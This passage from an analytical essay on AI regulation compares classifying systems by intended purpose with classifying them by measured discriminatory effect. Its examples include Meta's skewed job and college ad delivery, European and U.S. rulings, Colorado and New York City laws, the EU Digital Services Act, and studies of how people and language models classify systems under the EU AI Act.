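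How long that argument would hold depends on what counts as a significant change. Under Recital 177 of the Act, the term means much the same as "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment. An ad system that was already running has never had such an assessment. Platforms constantly retrain and adjust these systems, so a regulator would have to decide which changes ended the exemption without the assessment that the definition relies on.

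## Laws and rulings that judge a system by its effects

Equality law already covers ad delivery software, whatever its tier under the AI Act. In 2025 two European equality bodies and an American court ruled on complaints about Facebook's software. None of the rulings depended on whether Meta had built the software for job or education ads.

### Two European rulings on job ads

Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, and Global Witness filed a complaint against Facebook with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that hears discrimination cases. As evidence, they used the test ads Global Witness had run with neutral settings. Because Global Witness was the advertiser, Meta could not blame an employer's choices for the skew.

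According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute's ruling of 18 February 2025 treated showing job ads to Facebook users as a service, which made Meta's Irish subsidiary, as the provider, answerable under Dutch equal-treatment law. The Institute then followed the usual European rule on proof, under which a complainant must establish facts that support a presumption of discrimination and the other side must then disprove it. The test ads were enough for the presumption, and the complainants did not have to find out which part of the software caused the skew or measure it against random delivery.

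Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Agency that Meta also acknowledged at the hearing that its software used data including age, interests, location and sex (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). The Institute found that Meta had not refuted the claim that the data on sex could promote stereotyping. It held that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex and had a duty of care to monitor its software for stereotyping and neutralise any it found.

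The Institute did not find age discrimination, although Bannor said the complainants' data showed that some age groups saw the ads more than others. An uneven audience was therefore not enough by itself to win the claim.

MediaLaws' commentary on the ruling, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, describes the practice as seemingly neutral. That description is generous to Meta if the software uses a person's sex as an input, which would normally count as direct discrimination and be harder to defend than indirect discrimination. European law allows direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) gives the example of a women's clothing brand that recruits only women as models.

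The Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, issued the French ruling on 10 October 2025 after a complaint from the women's rights group Fondation des Femmes. It too found indirect discrimination by sex, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog gave Meta Ireland and Facebook France three months to act on its recommendations, NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reported. Meta rejected the ruling in November and said it was considering its options.

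Both bodies therefore held the platform responsible for ad delivery, and neither accepted a justification. Meta's best justification would have been that its system shows people ads they find interesting and gets advertisers clicks. But a European court would also ask whether the skew was necessary for that aim, and Meta had already been running a correction on American job ads since October 2023. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness complained to CNN that Meta had not made the same changes worldwide. Meta could have replied that the correction raises advertisers' costs, and the audit by Imana's team suggests it did little for ads labelled as job ads.

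Neither ruling requires Meta to act. CNN's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the Dutch opinion is not legally binding, although a court would have to consider it if the case went further. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told CNN that the opinion could lead the data protection regulator to fine Meta or order changes to the software. The complainants had also gone to the data protection authorities in both countries. It is unclear whether Meta has changed how it delivers job ads in either country.

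### Education ads in Washington

The American case concerns the skew that Imana, Korolova and Heidemann measured in college ads. The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group in Washington, sued Meta in the local trial court on 11 February 2025. Its *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) accuses Meta of steering for-profit colleges' ads to Black users and public colleges' ads to white users. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying under the radar* notes that few other cases have been solely about ad delivery.

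On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court denied Meta's request to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). At this stage an American judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decide only whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The order therefore settles what a plaintiff must allege about a delivery system, but not whether Meta's system did what the complaint describes.

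In its complaint, the Equal Rights Center attributes targeting to Meta and the advertisers together, and delivery to Meta alone. It blames Meta for the delivery and makes no claim against the colleges.

Meta objected that the complaint did not show "unjustified disparate impact". Judge Williams applied the usual requirement that a complaint identify a particular practice that causes a disparity. The complaint met it by naming the delivery algorithm as the practice and Black users' greater likelihood of seeing certain ads as the disparity. The order sets no minimum size for the disparity and does not consider whether Meta could justify it, which Meta can still try to do later.

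Meta also relied on Section 230, the 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that others supply. Meta argued that the suit was about other people's content because the colleges had written the ads. In a footnote, Judge Williams addressed the argument that the ads were a but-for cause of the harm, since without them there would have been nothing to steer. She followed an earlier decision by her colleague Judge Kravitz that but-for causation is not enough for immunity. The harm has to originate in the content, and here it originated in the steering. The same reasoning would apply to a warehouse job ad, since the vacancy is harmless until the platform shows it mostly to men.

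The second part of the complaint challenges Meta's statement to users that it matches ads to people by relevance and value. The Equal Rights Center argues that this statement misleads Black users if race partly determines which college ads they see, and that omitting race from the explanation is also misleading. Washington's consumer law does not require proof that a company meant to mislead or that anyone was misled. Under the AI Act, a provider's sales material helps determine its system's tier. In this case, a court would compare similar material with what the system did.

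The Equal Rights Center may find its claims harder to prove than to allege. Meta objected that the Center had not stated how many Black users in the District had received such ads, or how many had then enrolled at a for-profit college and done worse as a result. Judge Williams left that question for later. The 2024 audit used voters in North Carolina, so the Center will probably need Meta's own delivery records for Washington. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* was still ongoing in September 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

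### Who measures, when, and against what

In all three cases, an outside group had to pay for the tests or find researchers who had already done so. Some newer laws make the company responsible for the testing instead.

| Rule | Who measures | When | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| American disparate impact law | The person or agency suing | After the practice has started | Others who were qualified or eligible |
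| European indirect discrimination | The complainant, until there is a presumption; then the company | After the practice has started | People outside the protected group |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed | The company using the system | Once in use, every year, and after major changes | No fixed baseline |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform, checked by an outside auditor | Every year, and before risky new features | No fixed baseline |

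American law has the most developed baselines, because employers and workers have argued over them since the 1970s. The usual comparison is with people qualified for the job, rather than the whole population. Under a rule of thumb they adopted in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as a sign of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

The four-fifths rule covers hiring and promotion, but it can also be used to judge how strict other limits are. In the warehouse example, men made up 60 per cent of the people online and 75 per cent of the ad's viewers. If nobody saw the ad twice, a woman online was half as likely to see it as a man, well below the four-fifths the rule requires. An audience that was 65 per cent male would have just passed. The Meta settlement's looser limit, a variance of 10 per cent, would have allowed an audience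 that was 70 per cent male, with women 64 per cent as likely as men to see the ad. In this example, the hiring rule is therefore stricter than the settlement's 10 per cent limit and about as strict as its 5 per cent one.

### Disparate impact without federal enforcement

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Under the order, agencies had to give low priority to enforcing this liability and review their pending cases. They also had ninety days to review court settlements that relied on disparate impact.

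The order's rationale is that the doctrine presumes discrimination from any difference in results, even where everyone had an equal chance, and so pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. This concern has some basis, since Meta's correction for housing ads estimates users' race and adjusts delivery until the racial mix is close enough to a target. But the order overstates how easily a gap leads to liability. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but required plaintiffs to show that a defendant's policy caused the disparity, so that nobody would have to use quotas. Judge Williams applied much the same causal requirement in Washington.

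An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. The 2015 decision still governs housing. Private plaintiffs, states and cities can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant rejected more than a hundred times is suing a company whose software screens applications for employers. A federal judge in California let the disparate impact claims proceed in 2024, on the theory that the software company was acting as the employers' agent. In May 2025, after the order, she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to be invited to join the age claim.

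Federal agencies now have instructions to avoid disparate-impact claims, which the case against Meta over housing ads combined with a claim of intentional discrimination. Women who never saw a warehouse job ad are unlikely to sue over it. A federal agency could demand the platform's records without waiting for a complaint, but if no agency does, these cases depend on state officials and on groups like the Equal Rights Center, which need an audit before they can begin. The Supreme Court's *Griggs* decision remains influential in Europe, where the concept of indirect discrimination developed partly from it.

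### Colorado's test of influence

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI, which classified a system by the part it played in a decision. A system was high-risk if, when in use, it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions were those that significantly affected someone's access to, or terms for, things like education, employment, housing, lending, insurance or health care.

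A substantial factor was one that an AI system generated, that assisted in making the decision, and that was capable of altering its outcome. Because the factor only had to be capable of altering the outcome, a regulator could avoid much of the difficulty with overdetermined results. In the auction, equal predictions alone would not have changed who saw the warehouse ad, because women still cost more to reach. The predictions would still meet this part of the test, because equal predictions would have changed who saw the ad at other prices.

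The test gives a different answer from the AI Act for the CV screener whose scores the recruiter never reads. The scores do not assist in her decision, so the screener is not a substantial factor in her office, although it would be high-risk at a company that interviews the ten highest scorers. This reflects the software's actual influence better, but the tier can change when a recruiter changes her habits, and the software's maker may not know which customers use it in a way that makes it high-risk.

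Ad delivery would have been a borderline case. An employer who rejects a woman has plainly made a decision about her employment. A platform that never shows her the vacancy has affected an "employment opportunity", which the act's wording also covered, but it could argue that she remained free to apply. The act treated flats and loans the same way as jobs, so the result would have been the same for ads for any of them.

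Developers and users of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, including unlawful unequal impact. A company using a system also had to assess the system's impact every year and within ninety days of a major change. It had to report any discrimination it discovered to the state's attorney general, who alone could enforce the act. The legislature did not say which comparison a company should use, so two companies with the same software could have reported different gaps.

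Businesses objected to the cost, and Colorado legislators postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they appear to have replaced it with a narrower act that begins in January 2027. The new act seems to cover software that materially influences a consequential decision, but to rely on notices and explanations to the people affected instead of yearly impact assessments. If so, Colorado will still use causal influence to decide which systems the law covers, but will no longer require anyone to measure their effects.

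### Assessing effects before anyone complains

A standard objection to judging systems by their effects is that the law then acts only after people have been harmed. The Dutch ruling came about two years after the tests behind it, and in the meantime Meta delivered every job ad with software that nobody had required it to correct. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, is the main attempt to act earlier without going back to judging systems by their stated purpose.

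The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services, including actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights such as the right not to suffer discrimination. They must specifically consider how their systems for selecting and presenting ads contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing their advertising systems. An independent auditor checks their compliance each year, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

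These duties cover much of what the AI Act's list leaves out. A platform has to consider skew in ads for flats, loans and universities as well as jobs, and no exemption depends on the purpose the platform states for its software. But the duties don't apply to small platforms, however skewed their ads. A specialist job site with two million users could show its best vacancies only to men and have no duty under Article 34.

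The timing rule has had one clear success. It requires platforms to assess any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launching it. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos, without submitting such an assessment. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards, without first having to prove that they had made anyone addicted. TikTok withdrew them within days and in August made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

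TikTok had no assessment to show, and judging the quality of an assessment is harder than establishing that one is missing. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had underestimated the risk of illegal products, because it had relied on general industry information instead of details of its own marketplace. The Commission could compare Temu's account with its own mystery-shopping results. For ad delivery, the equivalent would be to buy paired job ads in several countries and compare their audiences with what the platform had reported.

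When the platforms published their first reports in late 2024, civil-society groups, including the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, complained that the reports focused on what users post and gave little attention to risks from the platforms' own design. The groups also found too little data to judge whether the countermeasures worked. Without a prescribed baseline, a platform can describe a risk in general terms and call it well controlled. This problem resembles the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn of under the AI Act.

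The Dutch case gives a rough check on the assessments. Facebook's first was due in August 2023 and its second a year later. Both should have covered discrimination through ad delivery, and the Global Witness results were already public. Yet in February 2025, after two rounds of assessment, the Institute found that Meta had not shown that it met its duty to monitor stereotyping in its job ads. Meta may have had relevant work that it chose not to present, since it was also disputing the Institute's jurisdiction.

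More specific duties in the same law have been easier to enforce. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a suit by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, because users had trouble finding and keeping the option of a feed that does not profile them. Meta changed the interface for Dutch users in January 2026 while it appealed, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). A judge can look at a menu to see whether the option is there and whether the choice lasts, but cannot identify an unjustified difference in job ads that way, and the law sets no numerical threshold for one.

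Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers approved by a national regulator request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. That data could include the predictions and prices that helped determine who saw an ad. The law also requires a public archive of ads, and Meta's shows the age and sex of the people each ad reached in the EU. Anyone can therefore compare the audiences for a Dutch mechanic's vacancy and a Dutch receptionist's without buying either ad. However, the archive does not show who was eligible to see each ad and online at the time, so the comparison could show that the audiences differed but not how much the platform's software contributed to the difference.

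## The arguments for each test, and how each works in practice

Supporters of tiers based on purpose start from a company's need to know its legal duties when it is deciding whether to build a product. Evidence of the product's effects can come much later. For example, Meta's public archive shows who saw a Dutch job ad for a mechanic, but only after the ad has run.

### The case for purpose and the case for effect

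A provider usually knows what it intends to sell before it writes any software. If the tier depends on that intention, the provider and its investors can budget for the duties. Compliance costs matter to small firms. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a study of German startups by a non-profit that helps companies adopt AI, cites a 2021 estimate for the European Commission that put the first-year cost of compliance for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees. Median funding among the startups ranged from €1.4 million to €2.4 million across the tiers, so the cost could be between a tenth and a fifth of what a typical startup had raised.

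A purpose test also puts the duties on the company best able to carry them out. The maker of a CV screener chose its training data and can retrain it, whereas an employer who rents it may see only a score. If 500 employers rent the screener, the maker can assess it once.

Gasiola and colleagues offer a deeper defence of the intended-use test. They read the AI Act as putting severity first, since lawmakers listed the uses in which a mistake would be grave and left probability mostly to the exemptions. If a regulator instead multiplied the probability of a harm by its severity, a one-in-a-million chance of a harm scored at 1,000,000 would get the same rating as a certain harm scored at 1, though most people would worry more about the catastrophe. Purpose is a good guide to severity, because missing a job matters more than missing a shoe sale whichever software is responsible, but it is a much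 worse guide to probability, as the skew in the warehouse ad shows.

The first argument for an effect test is that the provider writes the purpose, so a company that wants a lower tier can describe a tool for ranking applicants as a tool for organising documents. Even an honest description can mislead, because a system with a neutral purpose can do harm, as the ad experiments found. A purpose test also burdens some harmless systems, such as the CV screener whose scores the recruiter never reads. In one of the appliedAI Institute's examples, software that plans shifts from predicted customer numbers might be low-risk, while software that uses employees' characteristics could easily be high-risk. The second program would carry the heavier duties even if both produced the same rota.

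### How reliably people and models classify by purpose

Classifying systems by purpose may not give companies much certainty. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, the initiative from which the institute takes its name, applied drafts of the Act to 106 business systems from a public library. It judged 19 to be high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, but the other 42, or 40 per cent, were unclear. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anything from 18 to 58 per cent.

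Software that delivers job ads is hard to classify because it belongs to both marketing and human resources, and the results for those two functions differed. In marketing and sales, 13 of 14 systems were low-risk and one was unclear. In human resources, nine of ten were high-risk and one was unclear.

The institute acknowledges in its *Risk Classification Database* that missing details about some systems contributed to the unclear results, and that the 2023 analysis could not account for the exemptions in Article 6(3).

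For the 2026 study, the appliedAI Institute collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 German startups and classified them under the final text of the Act. It could not classify 69 startups, or 11 per cent. One sold software for analysing batteries, which might be high-risk if it performed a safety function. Another tracked people's movements on video, and the reviewers could not tell whether its product could also identify them. The fall from 40 to 11 per cent overstates the progress, because the institute gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use. A startup with one clearly high-risk product therefore counted as classified even if the tier of its other products was unclear.

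Of the 559 startups the institute could classify, 25.4 per cent were high-risk. It concludes that the European Commission's 2021 forecast, that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk, does not hold for German startups. But the forecast is a share of applications, while the institute's figure is a share of companies, which had about four uses each. If 7 per cent of uses were high-risk and spread among the startups at random, about a quarter of the startups would have at least one. The reviewers also did not apply the Article 6(3) exemptions, which would have lowered the count.

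Five language models made the first classification by majority vote, and two people then reviewed it. The reviewers agreed with the models on 501 startups, or 89.6 per cent. Of the 58 labels they found wrong, 57 were too strict, and 55 of those wrongly put a startup in the high-risk tier. If each of the 55 had spent the estimated first-year sum on one product, they would have wasted €12 million to €18 million in total. The true error rate may be higher, because the reviewers saw the models' label before deciding. The models seemed to miss no high-risk startups, but this may be only because reviewers seldom questioned a low label. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind today's.

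Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, measured errors against a fixed answer. They had one language model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit a given tier. A second, smaller model then classified the descriptions using the relevant articles of the Act. F1 in the table is a standard score that combines the two columns before it.

| Tier | Descriptions | Share the model found | Share of its labels that were right | F1 |
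|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% | 0.45 |

Overall, it was right 71 per cent of the time. Most of its mistakes were placing harmless systems in the limited tier, where the duties are light. It missed about 10 of the 86 high-risk systems and wrongly placed about 17 others in the high-risk tier, where compliance costs money.

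Real products would probably be harder to classify, because the descriptions were written from the text of the law and tend to echo it. The "right" answer was whichever tier the first model had been told to illustrate. Davvetas and colleagues also defined the limited tier partly by Article 10, which sets data rules for high-risk systems. They told the classifying model to consider potential misuse, although a high-risk classification depends on intended use. This may have led it to put some harmless systems in too high a tier.

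People applying the EU AI Act can mistake possible misuse for intended use. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built a web tool that turns the Act into a series of questions, and had 78 employees of one large company apply it to AI systems. When the tool asked whether a system was intended for a prohibited practice, several of the employees who were observed imagined how somebody might misuse the system, and so chose the wrong tier.

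Eleven of the 78 participants worked while researchers watched, and half of those who later answered a questionnaire felt confident using the tool by themselves. The other 67 worked alone, and 21 of them had trouble with particular questions. Nine named the same question, which asks whether any of about twenty EU product laws requires an outside check of the system. Schnitzer and colleagues saw several misclassifications but did not measure how common they were.

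Participants were most confident when their system had a clear purpose and setting. They struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development, which weakens the claim that a provider knows its system's tier from the start. They used worked examples more than the legal text, and the study recommends an official catalogue of them. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines now include many examples across sectors. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* (2026) advises businesses to plan around the draft.

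The intended-use test gives reasonable certainty for a product with one job, such as a CV screener. It gives much less for software with many uses, such as an optimiser that delivers every kind of ad.

### New York lets employers judge for themselves

New York City has the longest record of what companies do when they decide whether a rule applies to them. Its Local Law 144 has been enforceable since July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public, and candidates have been notified.

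An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the tool selects 25 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The law is a mild version of an effects rule because it requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no pass mark.

A tool needs an audit only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the city limited this to three situations: the tool's output is the only factor, is the most important factor, or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors. The law applies if an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 40 per cent and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, though the same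 people may get the jobs.

Employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether their tools fall under the law, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The 373 employers without an audit report may have used no such tool, may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, or may have been breaking it. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the study cannot give a rate of violation.

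In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17, according to the company blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to complain about a hiring tool, staff sent only three to the right place.

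The Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains part of the failure. Officials had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, and applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they could not complain about it.

New York's employers avoided the law by judging how much a tool mattered to a decision, so this evidence does not count against purpose tiers as such. The AI Act's purpose test would have covered a screening tool sold for hiring, however little weight a recruiter gave its score. New York's experience is a warning about the Act's exemptions, which also let a company assess for itself whether its software really influences a decision, although the Act's profiling rule and public register make it stricter than New York's law. A tier based on measured effect would have the same weakness if companies did the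 measuring and nobody could see which companies had not done it.

### What it takes to sort by effect

Measuring effects is expensive, especially for small companies. Gasiola and colleagues note that estimating a probability of harm may require going through billions of records or tracing consequences far downstream. Small samples are an equally difficult problem. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap between selection rates of 25 and 20 per cent, an auditor needs about 1,100 applicants in each group. An employer with a hundred applicants a year would need decades to collect that much data.

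The auditor also needs data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses New York's law as an example of a rule that doesn't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list the quantity and reliability of data and the coverage of demographic groups among the difficulties they had in automating these audits. They work for an auditing company and built a product to do this, so they have a commercial interest in audits but also more practical experience than most critics.

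Even an accurate impact ratio does not measure a tool's causal contribution to harm. Suppose a company's human recruiters selected women at 60 per cent of the rate for men, and a new tool raises this to 80 per cent. The published ratio of 0.8 would make the tool look at fault, although it had halved the gap.

Sorting systems by their effects also means waiting for those effects to appear. A platform can shorten the wait with a trial on a small share of its users, but the result may not last. In the auction described earlier, the warehouse ad was worth $10 for women and the highest rival bid was $12. If that bid fell to $9.50 after a sale ended, everyone would see the ad, and the skew would vanish without any change to the software. The ad system could therefore move between tiers with the shopping season if effect were the only test.

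Updates cause a related problem. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" makes a high-risk system legally new, so the provider has to assess it again. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that ranks emergency patients. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, its provider retrains it every night for about a month and adds fairness rules and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays steady, but the explanations become useless to patients' families, and doctors doubt that it is still the system the hospital bought.

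An unplanned change is substantial if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A planned change does not trigger a new assessment, so a platform that declared nightly retraining in advance could change who sees job ads every night and keep its original certificate, though it would still have to monitor the results. Ferrario proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system stays the same only if its function, its requirements and how well it meets those requirements are all unchanged.

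He also points out that the Act has no rule for deciding when two stand-alone systems that exist at the same time count as the same system. This matters a great deal for an effects test, because an auditor's measurements of a CV screener at 20 employers may not hold for the other 480, who have different applicants and set different cut-off scores. EU medical device law lets a maker reuse clinical data from another device if it shows that the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically similar. AI law would need a similar rule before one measurement could set the tier for every customer.

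A last objection is that it seems unfair to hold a provider responsible for an effect that nobody could have foreseen. European product liability law recognises a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. But moving a system up a tier only imposes duties from then on, and ad platforms can hardly call skewed delivery unforeseeable after the studies published in 2019. The greater danger is that companies will avoid measuring effects, since an unmeasured effect cannot move a system up a tier.

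### Four ways to combine the tests

A regulator could set a provisional tier by intended use and revise it on evidence. The appliedAI Institute similarly advises startups to treat classification as a process that lasts as long as the product does. Gasiola and colleagues' reading of the Act also supports this approach, since a regulator that puts severity first would estimate probability only where the possible harm is grave.

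Under such a scheme, the platform's job-ad service would start in the high-risk tier and its housing-ad service in the lowest tier. A good record could move the job service down, which the Act does not allow for an individual system that profiles people. Bad results could move the housing service up, but someone would have to produce those results, and the Act requires continuous monitoring only of high-risk systems. Unless systems in the lowest tier also had to be measured, provisional tiers would mostly move systems down.

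Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, want regulators to judge systems in concrete scenarios instead of broad areas of use. They borrow a framework from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that breaks risk down into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. For the warehouse ad, the hazard is the software's tendency to favour men. Exposure is the number of women looking for such work on the platform, and vulnerability is how few other ways they have of hearing about it. Response is what the platform does to correct the skew. The assessor then weighs the threatened rights against the system's benefits, such as cheaper recruitment for employers.

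This would separate cases that the Act treats alike. The same ad would pose more risk in a town where most employers advertise only on Facebook than in a city with several busy job sites. But the tier would be much harder to predict, since the platform delivers many thousands of job ads and each could be its own scenario. If the worst scenario set the tier, nearly every broad product would be high-risk, just as counting each startup by its riskiest use raised the share of high-risk companies. If the provider chose the scenarios, it could leave out the riskier ones, such as the town.

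New York's law and Colorado's 2024 act sort tools by their role in a decision, so much depends on what counts as a decision. New York's rules protect people who have applied for a job, which excludes a woman who never sees the vacancy because of the ad optimiser. If the city treated choosing who sees a vacancy as a hiring decision, the law would plainly apply, because no person reviews the optimiser's choices and it would be the only factor. An employer could not then avoid the law by adjusting a weight. For most hiring tools, though, this test would need a public record, which New York lacks, of which tools employers use and why they think the law does not cover them.

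The remaining proposal is a duty to measure that applies in every tier. The Dutch human rights institute came close to this when it ruled that Facebook had to monitor its job ads for stereotyping, a duty that did not depend on any risk tier. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a broader duty to assess effects, but only on very large platforms. Gasiola and colleagues would require estimates under more than one interpretation of probability, a useful safeguard against companies picking a flattering method.

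A platform with an ad optimiser could meet the duty and lose few clicks. Suppose it shows ten million job ads a day and picks the viewers of 1 per cent of them at random from the eligible people online. If optimised ads get 12 clicks per thousand showings and random ones get 8, the platform loses 400 clicks out of 120,000, or a third of 1 per cent. If each of the 100,000 random showings a day goes to a different person, the platform can estimate the male share of the available audience to within about 0.3 percentage points. It could then calculate how much its software contributes to the skew in ads for jobs, flats and loans, against a baseline that does not depend on which ads people had seen before.

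A small developer could not do this. A company whose screener handles a few hundred applicants a year would have to pool data with other companies or rely on tests with invented applicants. A universal duty would therefore need a threshold, such as a minimum number of people affected, below which a provider would only have to keep records that an auditor could use later.

The duty would also need to attach consequences to the results. New York only requires employers to publish a ratio, so an employer that reports 0.5 complies as fully as one that reports 1. For the platform, a regulator could impose high-risk duties if the platform's measured contribution to skew in housing ads was large, provided the regulator fixed the baseline in advance and used a metric that the platform could not satisfy by showing the ad to fewer men.

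## General-purpose models, which have no single purpose

An ad platform could meet a duty to measure its effects because each ad belongs to a category and the platform can count who sees it. The effects of a large language model are much harder to measure. Suppose the employer with the warehouse vacancy asks a chatbot to write the ad and later to rank the applicants. One applicant uses the same chatbot to practise for the interview, and another asks it how much pay to request. The company that trained the underlying model did not plan for any of these specific uses, and its customers make millions of unrelated requests on the same day.

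A list of purposes for a general-purpose model would be either endless or as vague as "answering questions". The model's effects are hard to trace because they depend on choices that other people make later. In hiring, for example, the developer trains the model, a software company builds a recruitment tool on it, the employer writes instructions for the tool, and a recruiter decides how far to trust its ranking of candidates. Any of them could introduce or correct a bias.

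Choosing a baseline is harder too. If the employer would otherwise have used a rival's chatbot that ranks people the same way, swapping the models would not change the ranking. Under the but-for test, neither model would count as a cause of the harm, just as neither the predictions nor the prices did in the ad auction. Comparing the chatbot with a recruiter who works without AI might give a different result.

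### Systems by use, models by capability

EU lawmakers dealt with this by regulating models separately from the products that contain them. A model is the trained software, and a system is what someone builds around it, such as a chatbot or a CV screener. Systems go into tiers by intended purpose, whichever model they use. Models carry duties that depend on what they can do:

| What the AI Act sorts | Test | Main duties |
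|---|---|---|
| A system | Is its intended purpose a listed use? | The high-risk requirements |
| A general-purpose model | Can it do a wide range of distinct tasks? | Documentation, information for companies that build on it, a copyright policy |
| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Does it match the most advanced models? | Testing, reducing large-scale risks, reporting serious incidents, security |

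*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials decide whether a model is general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which are separate from its draft on high-risk systems, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

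The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. The Commission can also amend the computing threshold as hardware and training methods improve.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives practical reasons for counting operations. Computing is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and for a given type of model it correlates strongly with capability. The most demanding training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold also exempts small developers. A regulator can know the number of operations before release, whereas the skew in an ad's audience appears only once people have seen the ad. But a computing threshold uses the size of the training run to predict what someone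 might later do with the model, rather than measuring the model's effects.

### When a chatbot counts as a hiring tool

A company that sells a chatbot for office work is selling a system, so the chatbot needs an intended purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, high-risk uses count as intended if the instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude those uses. The system is then high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable given what it can do. A provider that advertises an assistant for "any task at work" could therefore have a high-risk product even if it never considered recruitment.

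As with any other system, a provider that promotes its assistant to recruiters cannot avoid the high-risk tier by ruling out hiring in its terms of service. The Commission wants any limit on use to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. Otherwise any provider could avoid the tier by adding a sentence that few customers read.

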